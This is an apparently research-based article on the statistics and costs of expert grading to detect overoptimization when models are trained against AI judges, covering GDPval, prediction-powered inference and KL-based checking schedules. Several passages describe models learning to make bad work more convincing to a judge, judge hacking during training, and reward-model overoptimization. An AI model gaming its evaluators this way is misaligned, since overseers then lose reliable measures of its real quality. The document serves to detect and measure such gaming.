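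A change between two checks is harder to measure than a single result because both results have errors. If the second check uses new tasks and graders, the difference has a standard error of 4.8 points. The minimum detectable change, conventionally the smallest true change that would be detected 80% of the time, is 2.8 times that standard error, or about 13 points. The multiplier is the sum of 1.96, for significance at the 5% level, and 0.84, for the 80% detection rate.

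With GDPval's nine grades per task and a correlation of 0.3 between grades on the same task, the margin of error falls to ±4.1 points and the minimum detectable change to about 8. The 1,980 comparisons give about as much precision as 582 single grades on separate tasks.

The correlation of 0.3 is a plausible assumption. The 70.8% agreement that Patwardhan and colleagues measured implies a correlation of about 0.42 between two graders of the same attempt, if the win rate is near 50% and ties are rare. But most pairs of grades on a GDPval task are for different attempts, and these probably agree less. A correlation of 0.2 would give a margin of ±3.6 points, and 0.5 would give ±4.9.

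### More tasks or more graders

The table applies the same assumptions to five designs:

| Tasks | Grades per task | Total grades per round | 95% margin | Minimum detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 1 | 220 | ±6.6 points | 13.4 points |
| 220 | 3 | 660 | ±4.8 | 9.8 |
| 220 | 9 | 1,980 | ±4.1 | 8.2 |
| 660 | 1 | 660 | ±3.8 | 7.7 |
| 1,980 | 1 | 1,980 | ±2.2 | 4.5 |

One grade on each of 660 tasks gives a slightly smaller margin of error than nine grades on each of 220, and takes a third of the grading work. Extra grades on each task average out disagreements between graders and variation between attempts, but not the luck of which tasks the developer chose. Even with unlimited graders, 220 tasks would leave a margin of ±3.6 points. But someone has to write and review every new task, so a developer with a fixed set of good tasks may still want more grades on each.

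*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated comparisons of two models based on seven real datasets of human ratings. It found that, for a fixed total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item can give more reproducible results than collecting fewer ratings on more items. This seems to conflict with the formula above, which can't produce that result for any positive correlation. The likely explanation is that some measures compare a model's output with people's ratings item by item, so they need a precise rating for each item, while a win rate needs only a precise average.

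The formula also assumes that each grader's habits affect only one task. In practice, a small group of professionals grades many tasks, and some are harsher on the model than others. If 20 graders each grade 11 of the 220 tasks, and the model's win rate varies between graders with a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin grows from ±6.6 to ±7.8 points. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) similarly found that when separate groups of raters worked on separate batches of items, differences between the groups increased the variance, and a reliable result required more ratings.

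It therefore helps to spread the grading over many people and to have the same people grade both rounds. A consistently harsh grader lowers both scores by about the same amount, so the effect mostly cancels in the difference. If new people grade the second round, a difference in how harshly they grade could be mistaken for a change in the model.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) corrects for related results with the clustered standard error, which adds the correlations within each group to the usual formula. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the usual one. In an expert-graded check, each group could be the tasks that one person graded.

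### Is GPT-5.5 better than GPT-5.4 on GDPval?

OpenAI reported win-or-tie rates of 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 84.9% for GPT-5.5, without giving error bars or the number of grades behind each rate. If each model got nine grades on each of the 220 tasks, and grades on the same task had a correlation of 0.3, the 1.9-point difference would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. Two equally good models would then differ by at least 1.9 points about 38% of the time.

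The GDPval scores add very little evidence about whether GPT-5.5 is better than GPT-5.4 at this work. To detect a true gain of 1.9 points reliably with this design, OpenAI would have needed about 2,200 tasks, or some 20,000 comparisons per model. GPT-5.5 may well be better. It beat GPT-5.4 by 7.6 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks.

Larger differences in the same table are more informative. GPT-5.5 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 17.6 points, which is far too large a gap to be chance. It leads Claude Opus 4.7 by 4.6 points, just over two standard errors. That would normally count as significant, but the table allows many comparisons, which makes it more likely that at least one gap this large would appear by chance.

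These calculations treat the two results as independent, although both models probably attempted the same tasks. Miller encourages developers who compare models to report the average paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the models' scores. Readers could then use a more precise test.

### Comparing the same tasks before and after

A model that struggles with a spreadsheet task before training will probably still struggle with it afterwards. If both checks include that task, its difficulty mostly cancels when the developer subtracts one score from the other. If the second check uses new tasks, the model might score higher only because they are easier.

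Let $c$ be the correlation between how well the old and new versions do on each task, once graders' disagreements and variation between attempts have averaged out. If the win rate is about the same in both rounds, the variance of the change is:

$$\text{Var}(\bar G_t - \bar G_0) = \frac{2p(1-p)}{n}\left[\rho(1-c) + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right]$$

The first term in the brackets comes from the choice of tasks and shrinks as $c$ approaches 1. The second comes from graders and attempts, and only more grades per task or more tasks can reduce it.

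If $c$ is 0.8, nine grades on each of 220 reused tasks can detect a change of 5.0 points, compared with 8.2 when the tasks are new. With one grade on each of 660 tasks, reuse lowers the detectable change only from 7.7 to 6.7 points. Repeated grades help much more when the tasks stay the same because, once difficulty cancels, most of the remaining error is the kind that repetition removes. Spreading the same 1,980 grades over 1,980 tasks is still better and could detect a change of 3.9 points, but the advantage is smaller than with new tasks.

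*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found a similar pattern in more than 100,000 comparisons between pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models tested on separate problems would have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Testing both models on the same problems reduced this to 8 points, and also averaging each model's score over many answers per problem reduced it to between 2 and 4.

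Averaging works so well there because, when both models answer the same questions, the variation between a model's answers to one question usually exceeds the variation from the choice of questions. Wang's data come only from tests with correct answers, which a program can mark consistently. In a gold check, the graders also disagree with each other, and professionals can't grade dozens of attempts at every task, so the gains from averaging will be smaller than on HumanEval.

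Producing another attempt usually costs little compared with having a professional grade it. GDPval had three people grade each of three attempts, but nine people could each grade a different attempt instead. This would reduce the margin from ±4.1 to about ±3.9 points if grades on different attempts have a correlation of 0.26. Some attempts would still need two graders so that the developer can measure how far graders agree.

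Even in a paired comparison with $c$ at 0.8, GPT-5.5's 1.9-point lead would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the lead could still be due to chance.

### Comparing the two versions directly

A direct comparison between the old and new deliverables builds the pairing into each verdict and leaves only one win rate to measure. The number of tasks needed, with one grade each, is roughly:

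$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.8 \times 0.5}{d}\right)^2$$

$d$ is how far the true win rate is from 50%. If the new version would win 60% of comparisons, $d$ is 0.1 and the developer needs about 196 tasks.

Results from medical and science training runs suggest how many tasks a check needs. In the strong-judge medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues, the panel without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. If professionals had the same preferences, about 25 tasks would be enough to detect the decline. The check would need about 130 tasks in science, where the trained model won 37.6% of comparisons, and about 400 on HealthBench prompts, where the untrained model won about 57% of the clear decisions. With real professionals, it would probably need more, because their disagreements pull the win rate toward 50%.

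A few dozen expert verdicts can reveal a bad failure but could easily miss a mild one. A check that finds no significant change should be reported with its confidence interval. For example, if the new version wins 52% of 220 direct comparisons, the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 59%, so the new version could be usefully better or slightly worse.

### Fixing the question in advance

Graders can produce many results from the same deliverables: wins, wins or ties, severity ratings, rubric marks and separate scores for each file type. If the developer looks at all of them and reports the most striking one, the chance of a false alarm can exceed the usual 5% limit. The developer should choose one main measure before grading starts and use the others only to suggest what to test in a later check. Each additional look at the data during training also raises the chance of a false alarm.

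A developer that only wants to know whether the work has improved can use a one-sided test, which requires about a fifth fewer tasks. But the developer then can't call any decline significant, however large. This usually makes a one-sided test a poor choice when checking for overoptimization, because a decline is one of the main things to look for.

The plan should also include the smallest change that would affect a decision. If the developer would stop training after a five-point fall, a check that can detect only falls of 13 points or more isn't much use. If the developer would act only on a 20-point fall, collecting nine grades on each of 220 tasks would waste most of the graders' time.

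### What five tasks per occupation can show

An average over many occupations can hide a serious decline in one. If a model's win rate fell by 40 points on GDPval's five legal tasks and rose by one point on the other 215, its overall score would rise by less than a tenth of a point. This could happen if the training judge misses legal errors in well-presented memos, while rewarding tidy files makes the model's other work slightly better.

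Five tasks are too few to reveal most such declines. If one lawyer compares the old and new memo for each task and prefers the old one all five times, the result still isn't significant at the 5% level, because one in 16 such checks would favor the same model all five times even if the two models were equally good. With nine grades per task, the margin for a single occupation is about ±27 points. If the two rounds use the same tasks, with $c$ again at 0.8, the check will usually detect a true change only if it is at least about 33 points.

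At this sample size, the margins of error are also unreliable. The usual formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the formula on simulated data with known true scores. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. If a model wins all five comparisons, the formula gives a win rate of 100% with a margin of error of zero.

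Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older method that still works for small samples. With five wins out of five, the Wilson interval is 57% to 100%, and with four out of five, it is 38% to 96%. These figures assume one grade per task. Treating nine grades on each of five tasks as 45 independent results would make the interval far too narrow.

Testing every occupation separately also produces false alarms. If training changed nothing, tests on 44 occupations would still flag about two of them on average, with a 90% chance of flagging at least one. Patwardhan and colleagues report that win rates differ widely between occupations, and that in some occupations every model's win rate is low. With so few tasks in each occupation, the exact ranking of occupations isn't very reliable.

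It would be better to choose one or two occupations in advance, such as those with the most training tasks, and collect enough tasks from each. With one grade per task, a direct comparison on about 50 tasks can detect a score that is 20 points away from even. That is more than the 30 tasks per occupation in GDPval's full set.

For the remaining occupations, the graders' written reasons may be more useful than win rates. A lawyer who finds that a memo cites a repealed statute has found a real error, even if the sample is too small to estimate how common such errors are. Discussing small sets of difficult tasks, Wang similarly points out that an interviewer can learn a lot from how a candidate solves one problem, while most model tests record only success or failure.

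### Differences between training runs

Everything so far concerns the quality of one trained model. Training it again with the same data and settings but a different random seed would produce a somewhat different result. In Yang and colleagues' rubric-dropout experiments, two runs with identical settings ended with gold scores of 26.2 and 23.1. More grading would measure each model more precisely, but it would not reduce the variation between runs.

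Whether variation between training runs matters depends on the decision. A developer choosing between the old model and one particular checkpoint only needs to know which does better work. They can ignore variation between runs because customers will use that checkpoint, not the average of several possible ones.

A developer who wants to know whether a new training judge is better than the old one might train one model with each. If the true win rates of repeated training runs vary with a standard deviation of three points, the difference between the two models has a 95% margin of about ±8 points even with perfect grading. The developer would need several runs with each judge to detect a five-point improvement.

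Dividing the grading among models from several training runs reduces the standard error at no extra grading cost. If the run-to-run standard deviation is three points, nine grades per task on one model give a total standard error of about 3.6 points for the training method, while three grades per task on each of three models give about 2.7. The developer has to pay for two more training runs, which may be affordable for a small model but not for a large one.

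Run-to-run variation also differs between tests, so a developer can't safely borrow a figure for it from another test. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine, significant differences were more common than expected by chance. They were less common on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text.

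Neighboring checkpoints within a run vary too. In one comparison on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, Wang averaged results over five consecutive checkpoints of each of two models in training, which raised the difference between the models from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. A gold check could likewise draw its deliverables from several neighboring checkpoints without adding any grading. The result would apply to that stretch of training, so the developer would still have to check the version it plans to release.

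Averaging neighboring checkpoints doesn't show how another run would turn out, since the checkpoints share the same seed and history. A smooth training curve also doesn't show that the gain would hold on other tasks. Wang points out that every point on the curve usually comes from the same questions, so the curve can look steady even when different questions would have given a different result.

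## What a check costs and how to make it cheaper

More tasks and graders make a check more precise, but professionals' time is expensive. Language models are cheap but can take over only some of the grading, so most of the savings come from changing what the experts compare and how often.

### The price of GDPval's design

GDPval's full design needs 1,980 comparisons per model, each taking over an hour. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that the average task in the public set is worth $398.46 and takes 9.49 hours, which implies a wage of about $42 an hour. At that rate, grading one model costs at least $83,000, and grading ten checkpoints costs over $800,000.

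The real cost is probably higher. A grader who is new to a task needs 109 minutes on average, worth $86 by the paper's estimate. If nine different people graded each task, each would be new to it, and one check would cost about $170,000. These figures also use the median wage for each occupation, which Patwardhan and colleagues say likely understates what such experienced people cost. They don't publish what OpenAI paid. At $150 an hour, even one-hour comparisons would cost almost $300,000, before recruitment, training and quality control.

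Whether a developer can afford the check depends on how much it spends on training. Training a small model for a week on eight rented GPUs at $3 an hour each would cost about $4,000, a twentieth of the price of the cheapest version of the check. For a developer that spends $50 million on a model, ten checks at $83,000 each would add less than 2% to the cost.

The tasks cost money too. At $398 each, 220 tasks represent about $88,000 of professional work, not counting reviews. The developer pays this only once, as long as the tasks stay secret.

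### Correcting a judge with a few expert grades

Prediction-powered inference is a method for combining many cheap scores with a few expensive ones. Suppose a judge scores 2,000 of a model's deliverables and gives them an average of 0.70. Experts then grade a random 200 of them without seeing the judge's scores. On those 200, the judge's average is 0.71 and the experts' is 0.58, so the judge overrates the work by about 0.13. Subtracting this from the judge's overall average gives a corrected score of 0.57:

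$$\hat G = \bar A_N + (\bar H_n - \bar A_n)$$

$A$ is the judge's score and $H$ is the experts' score. The judge scores $N$ deliverables, and experts also grade $n$ of them.

The corrected score is right on average however bad the judge is, because the bracketed term removes the judge's average error. Even the training judge can do the scoring, and the correction then also shows how far that judge overrates the work.

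A bad judge can still make the result less precise, so it helps to give its scores a weight, $\lambda$:

$$\hat G_\lambda = \bar H_n + \lambda\,(\bar A_N - \bar A_n)$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is the same as the first formula, and with $\lambda = 0$ it doesn't use the judge's scores. In the example, the judge scored the experts' sample slightly higher than the whole set (0.71 against 0.70), so the sample probably contains slightly better work than the whole set does. The formula lowers the experts' average a little to compensate.

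If the judge scores a very large number of deliverables, its overall average has almost no random error. The variance of the estimate is then:

$$\text{Var}(\hat G_\lambda) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\sigma_H^2 - 2\lambda r\,\sigma_H\sigma_A + \lambda^2\sigma_A^2\right]$$

Here $\sigma_H$ and $\sigma_A$ are the standard deviations of the experts' and the judge's scores, and $r$ is the correlation between them. The variance is lowest at $\lambda = r\sigma_H/\sigma_A$, where it equals $\sigma_H^2(1-r^2)/n$, compared with $\sigma_H^2/n$ without the judge. The developer can therefore reach the same precision with $1-r^2$ times as many expert grades. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no other unbiased method can do better when scores are yes-or-no and experts grade a random sample.

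### What the formula gives for GDPval

If ties are rare and both the judge and the experts prefer the model half the time, then $r$ is twice their agreement rate minus one. GDPval's automated grader, with 65.7% agreement, has a correlation of about 0.31 with a single expert:

| Source of the cheap scores | Agreement with an expert | $r$ | Expert grades needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval's automated grader | 65.7% | 0.31 | 901 |
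| Another expert | 70.8% | 0.42 | 827 |
| A much better judge | 85% | 0.7 | 510 |
| A nearly perfect judge | 95% | 0.9 | 190 |

The automated grader reduces the number of expert grades needed by only about a tenth, and only if it is given the right weight. With a weight of $\lambda = 1$, the developer would need about 1,370 expert grades to match the precision of 1,000 without the automated grader.

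The last two rows may be unattainable for this kind of work, because no judge can predict the random part of an expert's verdict. If two experts' verdicts correlate at 0.42, a judge that perfectly predicted the average opinion of all experts would correlate with any single expert at only $\sqrt{0.42}$, or about 0.65, and would save about 42% of the grades. Experts would have to agree with each other about 90% of the time for $r = 0.9$ to be possible.

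Newer judges may be better than GDPval's, but the evidence is limited. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap model, to compare deliverables on GDPval's tasks. It agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (71.9%). By the same formula, that agreement rate would save about 19% of the grades. But with so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 84%, and the saving from 1% to 47%.

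These savings also assume that additional deliverables are free. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the share of deliverables that experts should grade when they are not. For a judge with the best weight, the formula becomes:

$$p = \sqrt{\frac{c_A}{c_H} \times \frac{1-r^2}{r^2}}$$

$c_H$ is the price of an expert grade, and $c_A$ is the price of one more deliverable with a judge's score. Patwardhan and colleagues' figures put the cost of a GDPval deliverable from GPT-5 at about 76 cents, so $1 is a reasonable guess for $c_A$ if the tasks already exist. With expert grades at $42 and $r$ at 0.31, experts should grade about 47% of the deliverables, and the total cost falls by less than 1%. If each deliverable needs a new task that costs even $10 to write, the formula gives a share above 1, so experts should grade everything.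 A better judge would be worth having, because with $r$ at 0.7 and $c_A$ at $1, the developer would save about a third of the cost.

### When the judge is no better than the model

Dorner and colleagues also prove a limit that holds even when $r$ is unknown. Suppose that scores are yes-or-no, that experts grade a random sample, and that the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time but no more often than the model succeeds. Then $r^2$ is at most one half, so no unbiased method can cut the number of expert grades needed by more than half, however many scores the judge gives.

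A high agreement rate between the judge and the experts doesn't guarantee that the judge will save any expert grades. Suppose a model fails 10% of its tasks and the judge is wrong on 10% of all tasks, so it agrees with the experts 90% of the time. At best, the judge rejects every failed deliverable and an equal number of good ones, so half of its rejections are wrong and $r^2$ is 0.44. At worst, its mistakes are exactly the failures, so it passes everything, and its scores carry no information and save no grades.

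The limit is higher if the judge is better than the model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can save at most three quarters of the grades, instead of half. A judge could be that much better where checking work is much easier than doing it, as when it only has to confirm that a spreadsheet's totals add up. Dorner and colleagues also point out that the theorem assumes random sampling, so a better way of choosing which deliverables to grade could help somewhat.

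In the experiments, the savings mostly stayed below the limit even when its conditions didn't hold. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers, using GPT-4 as the judge saved less than half the grades for all six models tested. With yes-or-no scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, judges saved more than half only when the best models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B.

The theorem applies to GDPval when the model beats professionals most of the time. GPT-5.5 won or tied in 84.9% of comparisons, so a judge would have to agree with experts more often than that for the limit not to apply. The theorem usually doesn't apply when graders compare the trained model with the untrained one, because the win rate may be near 50% and most judges agree with experts more often than that. In those comparisons, disagreement among the experts is the tighter constraint.

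### A new correction for every checkpoint

A correction measures the judge's average error on one model's work, and that error can change as training changes the work. Suppose the judge overrates the untrained model by 0.05 and the model at step 300 by 0.15. A developer who reuses the first correction at step 300 will get a score 0.10 too high, and may trust it more than the raw score because experts helped produce it.

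*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) gives an example of what an old correction can miss. At step 22 of a training run, the model wrote a fluent answer with one arithmetic slip, giving 1,550 instead of 12,000, and the judge accepted it. The data for calibrating the judge had included two answers to the same problem, both from before training.

Some corrections use error rates instead of an average error. The developer estimates how often the judge passes good work and how often it passes bad work, then calculates what share of the work must be good to produce the judge's overall pass rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses both rates in its estimate and can let them vary between kinds of output. But rates from an earlier checkpoint can make the corrected comparison worse than the uncorrected one.

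For example, suppose a judge passes 90% of good work and 50% of bad work, and half of the untrained model's work is good. The judge passes 70% overall. Training then teaches the model to make bad work more convincing, so that the judge passes 60% of it, but the share of good work stays the same. The overall pass rate rises to 75%, a false gain of 5 points. With the old rates, the corrected share of good work is:

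$$\frac{0.75 - 0.50}{0.90 - 0.50} = 0.625$$

The false gain is now 12.5 points, because the correction divides the new error by 0.40.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) measured this effect on successive versions of real agents. The main test used bug fixes by 35 coding agents on 250 software problems, with the projects' own tests as the gold score. Three judges' estimates of the change between versions were off by 3.8 points on average. Correcting them with the previous version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points. Part of this increase may be noise that the correction's division magnifies. In a second test, on 1,106 expert-labeled runs by web agents, the correction raised the error from 4.3 to 6.7 points. That relative increase was larger than in any of Li's simulations of a judge whose errors didn't depend on the agent.

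The judges' error rates varied widely between agents. GPT-6 Sol accepted between 2% and 69% of an agent's failed fixes, and all three judges accepted failed fixes more often when they came from stronger agents. As far as the study reports, nobody had trained these agents on the scores of Li's judges, so the error rates could change even faster in a training run with a judged reward.

This makes it risky to share one correction between models, although sharing saves money. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calculates that buying expensive labels for only 5% of outputs cuts the cost 8.8-fold, or 14-fold if five models share one calibration. Both figures are based on the prices of the two kinds of label and don't show that the cheaper estimate is equally precise. The 14-fold saving also requires the judge to make the same kinds of errors on all five models, which is unlikely if they are checkpoints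 of one model being trained to score well with that judge.

Even with a new correction each time, a judge helps less with measuring a change than with measuring a single score. Much of the judge's accuracy comes from identifying which tasks are hard, and task difficulty mostly cancels out when both versions do the same tasks. On the web-agent runs, the median correlation between the judges' and experts' verdicts was 0.62 for single scores and 0.46 for differences between agents. With 80 graded tasks, the judge narrowed the interval for a difference by 13% on the web-agent runs and by 5% on the coding problems. Narrowing the interval by 5% means that about 10% fewer graded tasks would give the same precision.

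The check also needs enough expert-graded tasks. In Li's simulations on the web-agent runs, the corrected intervals were meant to contain the true difference 95% of the time. They did so 94.1% of the time with 80 expert-graded tasks and 89.8% with 20. Intervals from the judge alone did so only 76.7% of the time.

### Grading the disputed work

Having experts grade a random sample seems wasteful when two judges already agree on most of it. The developer could instead send experts more of the work on which the judges disagree. The results remain valid if every deliverable has some chance of selection and the developer weights each grade by the inverse of that chance.

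Suppose judges disagree on 200 of 1,000 deliverables. The main judge overrates the disputed ones by 0.30 on average and the others by 0.05, so its average error over all 1,000 is 0.10. Experts grade half of the disputed deliverables (100) and a tenth of the others (80). The plain average error over these 180 is 0.19, almost twice the true value. If each graded deliverable counts twice when it is disputed and ten times when it is not, the estimate is again 0.10.

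Angelopoulos and colleagues show that an item's chance of selection should be proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error, up to a maximum of 1. In a test that estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1, this method reached a given accuracy with about 40% of the budget. However, the expensive grades in that test came from Gemini 1.5 Flash rather than from people, and the cheap judge was a smaller model trained to predict Gemini's verdicts. On a question-answering dataset with human grades, selection by the judge's uncertainty was only slightly better than random selection.

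Having experts grade disputed comparisons more often would probably save little on professional work too. Zeinali and colleagues found that pairs of cheap judges gave the same verdict on 72% to 77% of GDPval comparisons. Suppose two judges disagree on a quarter of comparisons and each agrees with experts on 72% of them. If every verdict is either for or against, each judge is wrong on about half of the disputed comparisons and about 21% of the undisputed ones. Under the best selection rule, experts would then grade disputed comparisons only about 1.6 times as often as the rest, which would save about 4% of the grades. Li tried a similar rule on the web-agent runs, oversampling tasks where the judge gave the two agents different verdicts, and got slightly wider intervals than with random selection.

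Selective grading also requires knowing where the judge tends to be wrong. In some tests, Angelopoulos and colleagues learned this by having the expensive rater grade the first 200 examples, but 200 comparisons could be the entire budget of a gold check.

Experts still need to grade some of the undisputed work, because a gold check has to find the errors that judges share. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for ranking several models. If the chance of asking people about some pair of models falls to zero, no well-behaved estimator can measure that pair's win rate with the usual precision, even with a judge's help. The paper's method keeps a minimum chance of asking about every pair and weights the judge separately on each, so the judge can count for little on a pair where it is unreliable. In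 synthetic tests, the method cut costs by up to 53%, mostly by relying less on expensive comparisons. A developer comparing many checkpoints could use it to concentrate on pairs that are hard to separate, but that wouldn't help when comparing only an old and a new version, since there is just one pair.

Selecting disputed work is more useful for finding out what kinds of mistakes the judge makes than for measuring how often it makes them. Twenty disputed memos with a lawyer's comments may reveal more kinds of mistakes than twenty random ones, and finding them doesn't require any weighting.

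### Fewer grades per task and shorter tasks

The choice of comparison matters more than any of these methods. Detecting a 60% win rate against the untrained model takes about 196 direct comparisons. Every grader is new to the task, so each comparison costs $86 and the grading costs about $17,000 in total, at most a fifth of the cost of GDPval's full design. The tasks also don't need a professional's finished deliverable, the most expensive part of a GDPval task.

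Grading 660 tasks once each gives a slightly more precise comparison with professionals than grading 220 tasks nine times each, and the grading costs about $57,000 instead of $83,000 to $170,000. But the additional 440 tasks represent about $175,000 of professional work, so the larger set pays for itself only after two to seven checks. For a single check, it is cheaper to collect more grades on the existing 220 tasks.

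Shorter tasks cost less to write and grade. The longest quarter of GDPval's public tasks take up more than half of the total working time, while the shortest quarter take less than two and a half hours each. If using shorter tasks halved the time per grade, the same budget would buy twice as many grades. With one grade per task, that would make the smallest detectable change about 29% smaller.

Short tasks may not measure the same thing as long ones. Padding is easier to spot in a one-page letter than in a 40-page report, and a short task has fewer steps in which errors can build up. If the training tasks are long, the check needs some long tasks too. The developer could still cut grading time, for example by asking for only one section of a report, provided the model does the same analysis as it would for the whole report.

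### A small check before a large one

A developer can also start with a small check and pay for a large one only if the result looks bad. Suppose experts compare the trained and untrained models on 50 tasks. If the trained model wins more than 25 comparisons, the developer continues training. Otherwise, experts grade another 350 tasks. At $86 per grade, the small check costs $4,300 and the large one another $30,100.

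| True win rate against the untrained model | Chance of needing the large check | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | $7,200 |
| 50% | 56% | $21,000 |
| 40% | 94% | $32,700 |

Grading all 400 tasks every time would cost $34,400. The two-stage design therefore saves the most money when training is going well, and it still sends nearly every serious failure to the large check.

The estimate of quality should come only from the 350 new tasks. The large check happens only after an unusually bad result on the first 50, so including those 50 would make the model look worse than it is.

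This design can miss overoptimization that starts after a real improvement. If the trained model's win rate against the untrained one rises to 75% and then falls to 60%, its work has become worse, but the model will usually still pass the small check. Evaluators should therefore run at least one large check regardless of the small checks' results, preferably one that compares the final model with both an earlier checkpoint and the untrained model.

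### AI help for graders

A model could also help the experts grade faster by summarizing each deliverable, checking its figures or listing possible errors. Zeinali and colleagues found that experts who used AI to do GDPval tasks took about 23% less time on average. If grading time fell by the same percentage, an $83,000 check would cost about $64,000.

However, an assistant that shares the judge's preferences would move the experts' verdicts closer to the judge's and hide part of the inflation. The two sets of verdicts would also correlate more strongly, so under the formula for prediction-powered inference, fewer experts would seem to be enough, even though their verdicts had become less reliable.

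Some kinds of help carry less risk. A program can check that totals add up, open every file, and highlight the differences between two versions without suggesting which is better. If the assistant does offer opinions, the experts can record their own verdicts before reading them, though this saves less time. The developer can also have experts grade a random tenth of the comparisons without any help. If the model's win rate is clearly lower on those, the assistant is influencing the verdicts. But if there are only a few hundred comparisons in total, a tenth is a few dozen, which would reveal only a large influence.

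## How often to check during training

When each check costs less, a developer can afford to check more than once. Comparing only the first and last versions of a model can show a gain even if the work got worse for half the run. In the medical run with the weak judge that Mahmoud and colleagues published in May 2026, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the model had lost part of its gain. Comparing only the start and finish would show a clear gain but miss the better model at step 200.

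A developer that saves checkpoints can go back to the better one, so it loses mostly computing time. That run took about a day and a half on 16 GPUs, and stopping at the peak would have saved less than a day. In a run that takes weeks on thousands of GPUs, stopping at the peak could easily save enough money to pay the experts.

### Measuring how far the model has moved

Training steps are a poor unit for planning checks, because a step at a high learning rate changes the model more than a step at a low one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the change in the model's behavior directly. The trained model writes some answers, and the developer calculates how much more likely each answer is under the trained model than under the starting model. KL is the average of the logarithm of that ratio:

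$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the trained model, $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $y$ is an answer written by the trained model. Suppose training changes only how often a lease memo ends with boilerplate, from 10% to 90%. Then KL is 0.9 × log 9 + 0.1 × log(1/9), or about 1.76. KL would be the same if the model had instead gone from citing the right clause 10% of the time to 90%, so it measures how much the model has changed but not whether it has improved.

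### A curve that rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality depends on this distance. They studied reward models, which learn from pairs of answers to predict which one a person would prefer. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a language model to score well with a small reward model and tracked its score from the large one.

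The gold score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted it well:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score since the start, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants estimated from the data. In these experiments, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every proxy, while $\beta$ was smaller for larger proxies, so the score peaked later and higher. The peak is where the slope is zero:

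$$\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the peak is at $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5:

| Distance $d$ | KL | Gain in gold score | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 56% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 | 81% |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 | 100% |
| 6 | 36 | 1.70 | 95% |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 | 75% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.79 | 44% |

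By $d = 8$ the model has lost a quarter of the gain, but it is still far better than at the start, so it would pass a single check at the end.

The curve is flat near its peak, so the start of a decline is very hard to detect. Gao and colleagues scaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of 1. If the scores of two versions vary independently by that much, the model at $d = 6$ would win about 47% of comparisons with the best version, and it would take about 2,900 comparisons to detect the difference reliably. At $d = 8$ it would win about 38%, and 130 comparisons would be enough. Missing the start of a decline does little harm, since little quality has been lost by then.

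Gao and colleagues advise caution in extrapolating from these results. The formula probably fails close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. They also think it might fail for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward, which theirs could not.

### Does the curve hold for rubrics and agents?

The rise and fall has reappeared in other settings, but the exact formula is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. A developer who fits both curves to a few early checks may get quite different predictions of the peak.

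The decline isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a judge that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so choosing the answers it scores highest does no harm. The paper also describes cases where quality falls immediately, or falls and then recovers. One bad check is therefore a reason to check again before abandoning a run.

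When Yang and colleagues trained models with rubric rewards, the gold score rose, peaked and then declined in both medicine and science at all three model sizes. In science, the smallest model's score peaked at 50.3 and averaged 34.4 late in training. But in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong judge, the HealthBench score stayed near its peak to the end. Both studies plot scores against training steps, so they support the general shape more than the formula.

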